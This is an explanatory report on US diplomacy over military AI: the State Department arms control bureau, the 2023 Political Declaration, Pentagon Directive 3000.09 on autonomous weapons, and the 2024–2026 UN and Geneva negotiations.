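# The US State Department's Arms Control Bureau and Military AI

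## What the bureau was, who ran it and what replaced it

The US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence and Stability (ADS) negotiated arms control agreements and judged whether other countries were keeping them. In its last years it also tried to persuade other governments to adopt common rules for the military use of artificial intelligence, chiefly through the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of February 2023. In July 2025 the department merged the bureau into a larger one.

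The bureau was called the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (AVC) when it issued the Declaration. Its name had changed by April 2024. *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (Kimball and Giacomo, 2024), an interview with the bureau's head on 4 April 2024, describes her office as "recently renamed". The bureau reported to the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security, one of the department's most senior officials.

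Most of the bureau's ordinary work concerned nuclear weapons, mainly in relation to Russia and China. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026, and Russia had already suspended its participation. The bureau's head told Kimball and Giacomo that US intelligence believed Russia had stayed under the treaty's caps through the end of 2023, but that her staff had less confidence in their own assessments without the treaty's verification procedures. In September 2023 Washington sent Moscow a note with ideas for what might follow the treaty, and Moscow rejected it three months later. In November 2023 the bureau hosted the first arms control talks with China in several years. It had also proposed that China give notice of missile test launches, as China already did with Russia, but China had not accepted the proposal.

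The bureau became interested in military AI because it already worried that a crisis involving nuclear forces could escalate by accident if one side misread the other or lost control of events. AI adds ways for that to happen. The bureau's head gave the example of an army that designs an AI system for one use and then moves it, unchanged, into a setting it wasn't built for. Any army can make that mistake, which is a reason for many armies to share standards.

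The bureau was also early in a wider shift toward addressing military AI in general. Diplomats had long approached the subject through autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, dates the growing attention to military AI in general from 2023. The Declaration takes this broader approach, while the older Geneva talks, held under a treaty on conventional arms, cover only autonomous weapons.

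### The officials and their method

Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary from 2021 to January 2025, presented the Declaration at an international summit in The Hague in February 2023. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary who ran the bureau, led the effort to get other states to endorse it. Her deputy, Paul Dean, is best known in this field for urging China and Russia, at a briefing in May 2024, to match an American commitment that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons.

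Stewart explained to Kimball and Giacomo why the bureau had started with a declaration and left a treaty for later. A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, while a political declaration records what governments say they intend to do, so a government that breaks its word risks only its reputation. Stewart denied that the United States opposed binding texts. She preferred to agree first on which conduct is harmful, then collect promises from as many states as possible, encourage those states to write the promises into their own laws, and negotiate a treaty once everyone shared the same definitions and could check compliance.

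Her model was the American campaign against destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. About 155 countries had backed a UN General Assembly resolution against such tests, and 37 had gone further by making a national statement or passing domestic legislation. Compliance is fairly easy to check because other countries can see the launch and the debris it leaves in orbit. As an example of the wrong order, she cited a treaty against weapons in space that Russia and China had promoted for years without an accepted definition of a space weapon.

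She saw two obstacles to a treaty on AI. Governments had no standard definition of AI, and the technology moves so fast that a legal text might be out of date within a week. She mentioned that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members update its lists of chemicals. Negotiators could write a similar procedure into an AI treaty, which rather weakens her point about speed. Verification looks like the harder problem. An outside observer can watch a missile destroy a satellite but cannot similarly see whether a person or a program chose a target. If a treaty has to wait until states can verify it, the wait could be very long, whatever the officials who set that condition intended.

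In the meantime, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to armies whether or not they use AI. It requires them to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. Governments disagree about whether AI and autonomous weapons need further rules, and whether those rules should be binding.

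### The Pentagon directive

The State Department could ask foreign governments to accept principles, but the rules for American forces come from the Pentagon. The main one for weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The directive was in large part a safety policy. Its stated purpose was to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful, and it listed possible causes ranging from human error and faulty code to jammed communications and enemy hacking.

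Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that this judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Somebody must assess the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon, and determine that it will be used "with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war", as well as with treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. After that the weapon can operate by itself. A person does not have to approve each attack, an arrangement usually known as having a human in the loop, though many readers think the requirement means this. Suppose a commander studies a stretch of coast, concludes that it holds enemy radars and no civilians, and launches a drone that finds and destroys a radar on its own. The commander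 has exercised judgment, though nobody approved that particular strike.

How much judgment is "appropriate" remains open. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The vagueness is useful because defending a ship against incoming missiles leaves less time for thought than a planned strike does. But it also makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that a weapon doesn't meet the standard.

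The firmer control is a procedural requirement that certain systems get senior officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding, in addition to the ordinary weapons review. Under the 2012 version, as the Congressional Research Service (2022) described it, these officials were the under secretary for policy, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary responsible either for acquisition or for research. The requirement covered lethal autonomous weapons and some semi-autonomous and human-supervised ones. The Pentagon can waive the review, and the United States Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, deals with notification of such waivers and with legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons.

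The directive does not ban any weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports that US policy prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy in 2023, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. He added that it does not cover science and technology work, the early research that comes before a weapons programme.

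Horowitz was presenting a revised version of the directive, which took effect on 25 January 2023, a few weeks before the bureau published the Declaration. He played down the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and attributed their timing to a Pentagon rule that officials must reissue, update or cancel every directive after ten years. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), from the Pentagon's own news service, also reported that the core was unchanged. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the revision did create a working group to support the senior reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes, but still called the directive an inadequate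 response to the ethical, legal and security concerns. These two judgments are compatible because a review process can catch an unreliable weapon without addressing the objection to machines choosing human targets at all.

A larger revision may be coming. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which Arms Control Today read as a sign that he would reassess earlier restraints. The AI company Anthropic refused to give up contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its terms on autonomous weapons were stricter than the Pentagon's own directive. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts that on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using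 the company's technology, and that Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

Trump ordered the rewrite on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an updated directive and requires it to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum also rescinds its predecessor from the Biden administration and says earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and commanders remain accountable. Controllability here means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "human judgment", which has been the core of American policy since 2012, though the omission proves little about the new directive.

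The 90 days ran out on 3 September. By late September the government had not published a new version, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), an article by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua relaying a Washington Post report.

Outside the Pentagon, the argument has been partly about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions over starting again, but sees a serious gap in the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, would go further and extend the definition beyond the drone or missile to the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike. This would matter a good deal in practice, because an ordinary missile fired by a pilot is not autonomous even if software chose the target, which is the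 choice that people worry about.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to settle what human judgment requires in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. The draft would write the directive's review process into law. According to Arms Control Today, it would also require that operators can supervise and stop a system, that the system has a fail-safe for returning to manual control, and that it keeps records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon had just proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds. Under the draft, that office would check that weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt.

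Better wording would not guarantee compliance. In an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, officials said that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Those guidelines are separate from the directive, though the projects surveyed included weapons with target recognition.

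### The July 2025 reorganization

Thomas DiNanno, who now holds Jenkins's old post, described the end of the bureau to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 24 March 2026. In his prepared statement, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (DiNanno, 2026), he said that the under secretary had previously overseen three bureaus: ADS, the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, and the Bureau of Political-Military Affairs, which handles arms sales and relations with the Pentagon. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's reorganization raised the number to five. It merged ADS with the nonproliferation bureau to form the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN), under Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw. It also created a Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET) and brought in the existing bureaus for counterterrorism and for narcotics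 and law enforcement.

DiNanno called the merger "long overdue". He argued that disarmament and nonproliferation are closely related, yet the two old bureaus "were often at odds with each other", though he gave no example. He also called the old department "sclerotic and slow moving". As evidence that the new arrangement works, he listed ACN's actions in its first months, mostly civil nuclear cooperation agreements, visa denials and efforts to stop sensitive shipments. Few of these relate closely to ADS's former work. New START had expired the month before he testified, with nothing to replace it, and DiNanno told the senators that it no longer served the national interest.

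DiNanno was defending his own organization, and his statement leaves out the downsides. On 11 July 2025, the State Department sent dismissal notices to more than 1,300 employees as part of the same reorganization. He praised a "leaner and more efficient" department but gave no staff numbers for ADS before the merger or for ACN after it, so his testimony doesn't show how much of the old bureau's expertise survived.

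DiNanno justified ET by saying that the old department had neither foreseen nor answered how adversaries could use new technology against the United States. This is too harsh on the department's AI work, since ADS had spent more than two years on the subject, but ADS had mostly worked on standards for all armies, including the American one, while DiNanno was talking about adversaries. ET is to counter their use of new technology in cyberspace, in space and under the sea, along with "malicious uses of artificial intelligence". It also leads the department's work on threats to national security from AI. DiNanno's two examples were presenting American AI security to other countries as the "gold standard" and penalizing adversaries who misuse AI systems.

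DiNanno did not expressly assign ADS's work on military AI to any of his five bureaus. On paper, ACN seems most likely to have inherited it, since its tasks include reducing unintentional escalation and preventing the spread of destabilizing conventional weapons. He mentions AI only once in his account of ACN, as a tool the administration wants for verifying compliance with the treaty that bans biological weapons. He does not mention the Declaration or the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Someone is still doing the work in some form, because American diplomats took an active part in those talks in September 2026.

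The presidential memorandum of June 2026 does not fill the gap. It gives the Secretary of State only one task by name, which is to develop a strategy for working with allies against threats that US intelligence agencies identify in foreign AI. Those agencies are to examine other countries' technologies, uses of AI, and "AI governance and policies".

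## The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI

The Declaration is a short list of practices that governments say their armed forces should follow when they develop, deploy or use AI. The United States launched it on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organized. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, print the final text with a commentary and stress that the Declaration adds nothing to states' obligations under international law. Steene, who works on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, helped to develop the Declaration, and he and Jenks say they want to promote it. Their commentary is therefore a good guide to what the drafters meant, but it is a poor basis for judging whether the Declaration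 works.

The summit also produced its own text, a "joint call to action" that fifty-seven governments agreed on, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article from the American Society of International Law. China joined the call, but Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not sign, and Russia was not invited. The call invited states to write national principles for military AI, and the Declaration was in effect a ready-made set.

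Much of the Declaration came from existing Pentagon policy. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020 (responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability), and NATO adopted very similar ones in 2021. Endorsing the Declaration therefore required very little change from allies that already applied NATO's principles, but more, at least formally, from countries without any policy on military AI.

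### From twelve practices to ten measures

The first version listed twelve practices, and Washington announced no endorsements for eight months. The final version lists ten measures because the drafters removed a practice on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and moved the promise to keep discussing military AI into the closing list of commitments. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), a copy in a database of AI policies, dates the final version to 9 November 2023.

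The final text is also looser in places than the February version. The earlier version said that states should adopt and publish principles for military AI, but the final measure says only that armed forces should adopt and implement them. The provision on taking appropriate care no longer mentions human judgment, the central idea of the Pentagon directive. The measure on training still refers to "context-informed judgments" by the people who use a system.

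The opening paragraph became stricter in one respect. The February version of the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) said that the use of AI in armed conflict must accord with international humanitarian law. The November version adds that all military use of AI must comply with applicable international law, including in peacetime. But the November measures apply "at relevant stages" of a system's life cycle, while the February practices applied "across the life cycle". The newer wording suits a country that buys its military AI abroad and has no design stage to supervise, and it probably made the text easier to sign.

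### What the measures require

The Declaration covers more than weapons. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" include software that advises commanders, combines intelligence data, runs payroll or helps decide whom to promote. Because the same ten measures must suit both payroll software and missiles, they rely heavily on the word "appropriate". The commentary says that testing and safeguards should be stricter where a failure could do more harm.

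Under the first measure, armed forces should adopt these principles and put them into practice. Under the second, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to ensure that they use AI consistently with their obligations under international law. Legal reviews, in which lawyers examine whether forces can use a system lawfully, are only one example. Steene and Jenks also mention training in the law of war and procedures for reporting violations. Under the same measure, states should also consider how AI could help them protect civilians. Under the third, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with "high-consequence applications", whether or not the systems are weapons. They do not have to oversee each later use.

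Three measures concern how developers build a system. States should give it explicit, well-defined uses and design it for them, which addresses Stewart's example of an army that moves an AI system into a setting it wasn't built for. They should also take proactive steps to minimize unintended bias. The measure is limited to unintended bias because an army may want some bias. Steene and Jenks give the example of promotion software that deliberately favours air defence specialists. The third measure is that "relevant defense personnel" should be able to understand and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. The commentary says explicitly that this gives nobody outside the defence establishment a right to inspect them.

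Two more measures call for personnel to exercise appropriate care at every stage, and for those who use a system or approve its use to have enough training to understand what it can and can't do. The training should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendations too much.

The last two measures concern failures. States should rigorously test a system's safety, security and effectiveness within its defined uses and throughout its life. If the system keeps learning after deployment, they should monitor it to make sure its critical safety features have not degraded. They should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Steene and Jenks give the example of a space rocket with software that monitors the flight and can trigger self-destruction faster than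 a person could.

### An example: a targeting aid

Suppose an endorsing state wants to field software that searches drone video for rocket launchers and gives a list of likely ones to an officer, who decides whether to attack. The software is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not fire anything, but an error could still kill civilians.

The state would first define the use, such as finding truck-mounted launchers in open country by day. Its lawyers might then review whether forces can use the software while meeting their duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. A senior official should oversee development and deployment, since a targeting aid is almost certainly high-consequence. Here the Declaration goes further than the Pentagon directive, which requires senior reviews only for certain weapons.

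Developers would keep records of the video they used to train the software, so that military auditors could see, for instance, that it contained few farm vehicles. They would look for patterns in the software's errors, such as more false alarms in one region than another, and try to reduce them. Testers would measure performance in open country by day. If the army later wanted to use the software in a city, it would have to define that use and test again. Officers would learn when the software tends to fail and practise rejecting its suggestions. The army would also need a way to withdraw the software quickly if it began to flag school buses.

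An army that did all this would probably field a better system than one that did none of it. But the Declaration leaves almost every hard decision to the state. It sets no maximum error rate and doesn't say how senior the official must be. It doesn't say how long the officer must look at each suggestion before attacking, or require an officer to approve each target. A state could carry out all ten measures and still give its officers a few seconds per target, if it considered this lawful and appropriate.

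Other countries would have trouble finding out whether a government has implemented the Declaration. The closing commitments include a promise to "release appropriate information" about implementation, but they set no format or deadline, and each government decides what is appropriate.

### Endorsements and the working groups

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. On 13 November, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 countries had joined the United States. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), published by the Pentagon's news service on 22 November, gives a total of 47 and lists all ten measures. By March 2024 the total had reached 54.

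Most of the early support came from American allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, though Libya, Malawi and Singapore also signed. The U.S. State Department (2023) list of endorsers from that November does not include China, Russia, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Israel or Ukraine. China's absence matters because it had accepted the summit's call to action nine months earlier, so it was willing to sign something on responsible military AI. Israel and Ukraine were absent even though both were at war and depended on American military aid.

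The State Department hosted the first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports 161 participants from 60 countries, so some governments attended without having endorsed the text. The endorsing states planned three working groups, on assurance (whether systems work as intended), accountability and oversight, to be chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. These groups could have defined "appropriate" more precisely, for example by agreeing on how to test a targeting aid, but they have not produced any well-known guidance or standard.

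### The argument over a non-binding text

Stewart preferred to collect promises before negotiating a treaty, which explains the Declaration's form, and her view of the dangers explains much of its content. In May 2023 she told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that AI could help commanders avoid unintended attacks and reduce civilian casualties. She attributed the risks to poorly designed or inadequately tested systems, and to users who do not understand the systems' limits. If those are the main dangers, engineering standards and training are a sensible remedy, and broad prohibitions could sacrifice the benefits. Jenkins called the American approach "responsible speed". A State Department official said in August 2023 that the Declaration would be a "launch pad for sustained dialogue" among its endorsers.

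The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected on the day of the launch. Its *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) quotes senior fellow Michael Klare, who found the principles "comprehensive and commendable" but not readily enforceable. He said any state, including the United States, could endorse them and then violate them "with impunity". His colleague Shannon Bugos pointed out that Washington had been resisting negotiations in Geneva on binding rules. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and saw it as an attempt to undermine the campaign for a treaty.

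*The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), a commentary that the Washington think tank CNAS published a week after the plenary, accepts that the Declaration is neither a treaty nor a detailed regulatory framework. It defends the Declaration as "a blueprint for a growing consensus" that would make military AI safer. The Declaration's final text also says that it does not prejudice discussions in other forums.

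The charge of sabotage looks weak. Austria and Spain had both called for negotiations on a binding ban, yet Spain endorsed the Declaration and Austria agreed to chair one of its working groups, so they evidently saw no conflict between the two. Klare's complaint about enforcement is harder to answer. The best defence of the bureau is that a treaty would also be hard to verify. This holds only if the Declaration's promises changed what armies do, and endorsers have not published enough to show that they did.

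### After January 2025

The diplomatic work ended with the change of administration. *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, a February 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, reports that the Declaration process held a plenary and set up working groups, then "stopped" in 2025. Just Security's July 2026 article *AI in the Military Domain* puts it more mildly, saying that the United States "has suspended its efforts". Neither article mentions an official announcement.

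The administration has stated its views more openly at the United Nations. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea brought a resolution on military AI to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes by majority and whose resolutions do not bind states. The committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted in favour. The vote on a follow-up resolution on 6 November 2025 was 166 to 5, with five abstentions, and this time the United States voted against. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the other votes against came from Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The full General Assembly adopted the resolution in December by 167 to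 5, according to the United Nations.

The main new element in the 2025 resolution was a three-day meeting in Geneva where states would exchange views. The United States said in its *Explanation of vote* that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared a first step toward a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology and American soldiers. It also said that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

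A three-day meeting controls nothing, so the objection has to rest on what might come later. It has some basis, because the UN Secretary-General had recommended a dedicated process on military AI and many states wanted one. But the Dutch delegate told the committee that the sponsors proposed to move step by step and had no fixed endpoint in mind, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. Even a permanent UN working group would be far from controlling any state's armed forces.

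Like the United States, Russia voted against the resolution, but for nearly the opposite reason. Russia objected partly to the idea of "responsible use", which the bureau had spent two years promoting. Its delegate said the idea had no basis in international humanitarian law and complained that the resolution promoted an exclusively Western approach built on it. Iran also objected to the idea, and abstained.

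The same explanation of vote is the best official evidence on whether the United States still stands by the Declaration, but it is ambiguous. The delegation called the United States the "gold standard" for the use of AI and cited the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles. It did not mention the Declaration, which would have been an obvious third example. But it also welcomed talks with other countries "outside the UN", a description that fits the Declaration's plenary. The Declaration has no withdrawal procedure, so the United States can stop working on it and leave its endorsement in place. The government seems to have done this, and it has not publicly renounced the text.

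The REAIM summits are a forum for talks outside the UN, but the third received fewer endorsements than the second. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States and about 60 other countries endorsed the second summit's "Blueprint for Action", while China declined. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China did, according to the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Dawn, 2026). The principles were non-binding, and much of their content was familiar from the Declaration, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. States were to share information on national oversight only "where consistent with national security".

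American policy only partly explains the low number. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign joint texts. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the summit process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear that rivals will ignore them. Support shrank as soon as the promises became more specific, which is a problem for the bureau's plan to move from broad promises to firmer ones.

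The Geneva meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 without the United States. Klare reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) that participants discussed the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many warned that such tools speed up decisions and leave less time for human judgment. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Participants reached no consensus on measures, though they largely agreed to keep talking. According to Just Security, most states wanted a new UN process, and China supported one. Russia said it could accept a dialogue that worked by consensus, which would let it block any result.

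On 21 October 2026, ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the UN was launching an initiative on the subject. American participation looks unlikely. In July, Just Security judged that the current administration would almost certainly not engage directly in any UN process on military AI, though it noted that Washington had not rejected the REAIM summits in the same way. Kenya will host the next REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

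## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Unlike the Declaration, the Geneva talks could produce a treaty. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. States adopted the convention in 1980 as a framework and can add protocols to it, each on one kind of weapon. It has five so far, including one on blinding lasers, and the newest dates from 2003.

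Diplomats first discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva at informal meetings between 2014 and 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group drafts texts and makes recommendations, and the parties decide at their own meetings what to do with them. Both work by consensus, so a single objection can block a text.

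A state seldom has to use this power openly, because the chair usually knows what the state will reject and removes it from the text first. In September 2026 the draft report contained a paragraph with the word "shall", which some delegations rejected as treaty language. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, deleted the whole paragraph because he feared that changing "shall" to "should" would weaken duties that states already had. He explained this on the Thursday of the final session, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria regretted the deletion but did not oppose it.

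The group's last mandate ran from 2024 to 2026 and gave it ten days of formal meetings a year. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) explains that the parties asked for elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Supporters and opponents of a treaty could therefore work on the same draft. Many of them favoured a two-tier structure: a ban on autonomous weapons that armies cannot use in compliance with international humanitarian law, and limits on all others. They disagreed about which weapons belonged in each tier.

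They also disagreed about the definition, because it determines which weapons any rule would cover. The draft the group considered in its final week defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. It excluded systems for which the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target, so a missile that a pilot fires at a particular tank would fall outside the definition. But if software found the tank and passed it to a missile as a target without anyone choosing it, the software and the missile could together count as one autonomous weapon. France said explicitly that the components could be in different places.

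The United States wanted the definition to include the words "with lethal force", according to another transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Bruun and colleagues report that most states had argued in 2025 for dropping lethality because it depends on how an army uses a weapon, and including it could open a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy objects.

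### The American position under Biden

The Biden administration held that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient, and it opposed a new treaty. In December 2021 Joshua Dorosin, a deputy legal adviser at the State Department, told the expert group that the best way forward was a non-binding code of conduct.

Dorosin worked in the department's Office of the Legal Adviser, not in the bureau. Lawyers from that office had spoken for the United States since the early informal meetings, and Pentagon lawyers and policy officials worked alongside them. The bureau held the same policy and defended the American view of military AI in other forums, as Stewart did at the Conference on Disarmament, but it does not seem to have led the delegation. This is unsurprising because most of the argument in Geneva is about what the law of war already requires.

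In March 2023, a few weeks after the Declaration, the United States and allies including Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons. The articles were written like a treaty, but the sponsors based them on existing law. They would have prohibited autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians, those that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, and those whose attacks would not be the responsibility of a human command.

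Other autonomous weapons would have remained lawful if armies could anticipate and control their effects as far as the law requires. Armies could do this by restricting the types of target, the area and the length of an operation, by fitting mechanisms that deactivate the weapon, and by training its operators. The prohibitions would have required little of the sponsors, because armies may not use the prohibited weapons anyway. The practical measures were more useful, since the general rules of war don't specify how long a drone may search for targets on its own.

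### The case for a treaty

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for new prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand and predict. It has also called for restrictions on all other autonomous weapons. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for similar prohibitions in November 2026, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

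The ban on targeting people is the main difference in substance from the American draft. A drone that can reliably tell soldiers from civilians and kills only soldiers might comply fully with existing law, and the 2023 articles would have allowed it. Many supporters of a treaty would still ban it because they think a machine should not select a human being to kill, and clarifying existing law cannot meet that objection. Sri Lanka told the expert group that such weapons cause "digital dehumanization", and the Holy See argued that moral judgment involves conscience and cannot be reduced to calculation.

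Austria warned that without new rules, each country would develop its own interpretation of the law. Turkey opposed stronger wording, but its position also illustrated Austria's concern. It objected to a paragraph on legal reviews of new weapons because the language came from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Turkey has not joined. The United States hasn't ratified that protocol either. Existing law is therefore not quite the same for every army, which weakens the claim that it is enough.

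States also disagreed about whether existing law requires human control. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argued in 2025 that the law implicitly requires it. The United States replied that human control and judgment are useful guidance for obeying the law but not legal requirements in themselves.

The United States has responded to the case for a treaty by arguing that experts should first work out in more detail how existing rules apply. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the US delegation called for several more years of work, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states meet their obligations, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. This position has some merit, because the group had not settled basic points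 such as when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. But Austria had argued earlier in the meeting that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues, which is a fair complaint after more than ten years of talks.

Russia went further at the same meeting. It saw no convincing argument for any new restriction, and it wanted each state to decide for itself how humans would control these weapons. India also preferred more deliberation and worried about stigmatizing new technology.

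### September 2026: the expert group's report

The expert group held its final session from 31 August to 4 September. On the first day, Brazil spoke for 39 parties that considered the chair's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and the African parties took the same view in a separate statement. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it.

By Thursday the chair had softened several paragraphs, and Switzerland called the result the minimum it needed. Canada said it could accept the text as presented, and South Korea was ready to do so despite some reservations. Australia and Japan broadly supported it, and Britain praised its balance. All of these countries except Switzerland had sponsored the draft articles with the United States in 2023, so the American objections that followed put Washington at odds with its former partners.

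The group adopted its report in the early hours of Saturday. Human Rights Watch found that the final version had dropped the draft's references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and the design and development of weapons. The final version also referred only to international humanitarian law, while the draft had covered international law as a whole. That change leaves out human rights law, which matters if police use autonomous weapons outside a war.

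IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post account of the last day. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors, after the UN had switched off its cameras and civil society observers had left. They removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, the provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Each delegation had about ten lawyers, and 谭 adds that the changes came too fast for smaller delegations to keep up.

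The evidence for who made the changes is weaker than the evidence for what changed. The Post relied on three unnamed people familiar with the talks and on documents it reviewed. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", but it campaigns for a treaty. Austria complained publicly that "a few delegations" had made changes at the last minute, but did not name them. These accounts are consistent with each other and with what both governments have said elsewhere, so they are probably right, but they don't show which deletions were American and which were Russian.

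Other governments wanted some of the same changes. Turkey had said on the first day that the text should not go beyond international humanitarian law, and it wanted to restore the word "adequately" to the passage on predictability and reliability.

Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that the United States had also lobbied outside the talks, formally approaching at least six countries to ask them to back its position on the draft. A senior diplomat told her that the US position had hardened over the previous six months and that Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty. All of this comes from anonymous diplomats. One of them took the approaches as a sign that the United States was trying to reach an agreement, which is plausible, since a government that only wanted the talks to fail could have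 just objected.

The deletions are hard to reconcile with the United States' own policy. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI include reliability and traceability, and 谭 notes that several provisions of the Pentagon directive resemble the deleted ones. The most likely explanation is that Washington accepts these standards as its own policy, which it can revise or waive, but does not want other countries to be able to hold it to them.

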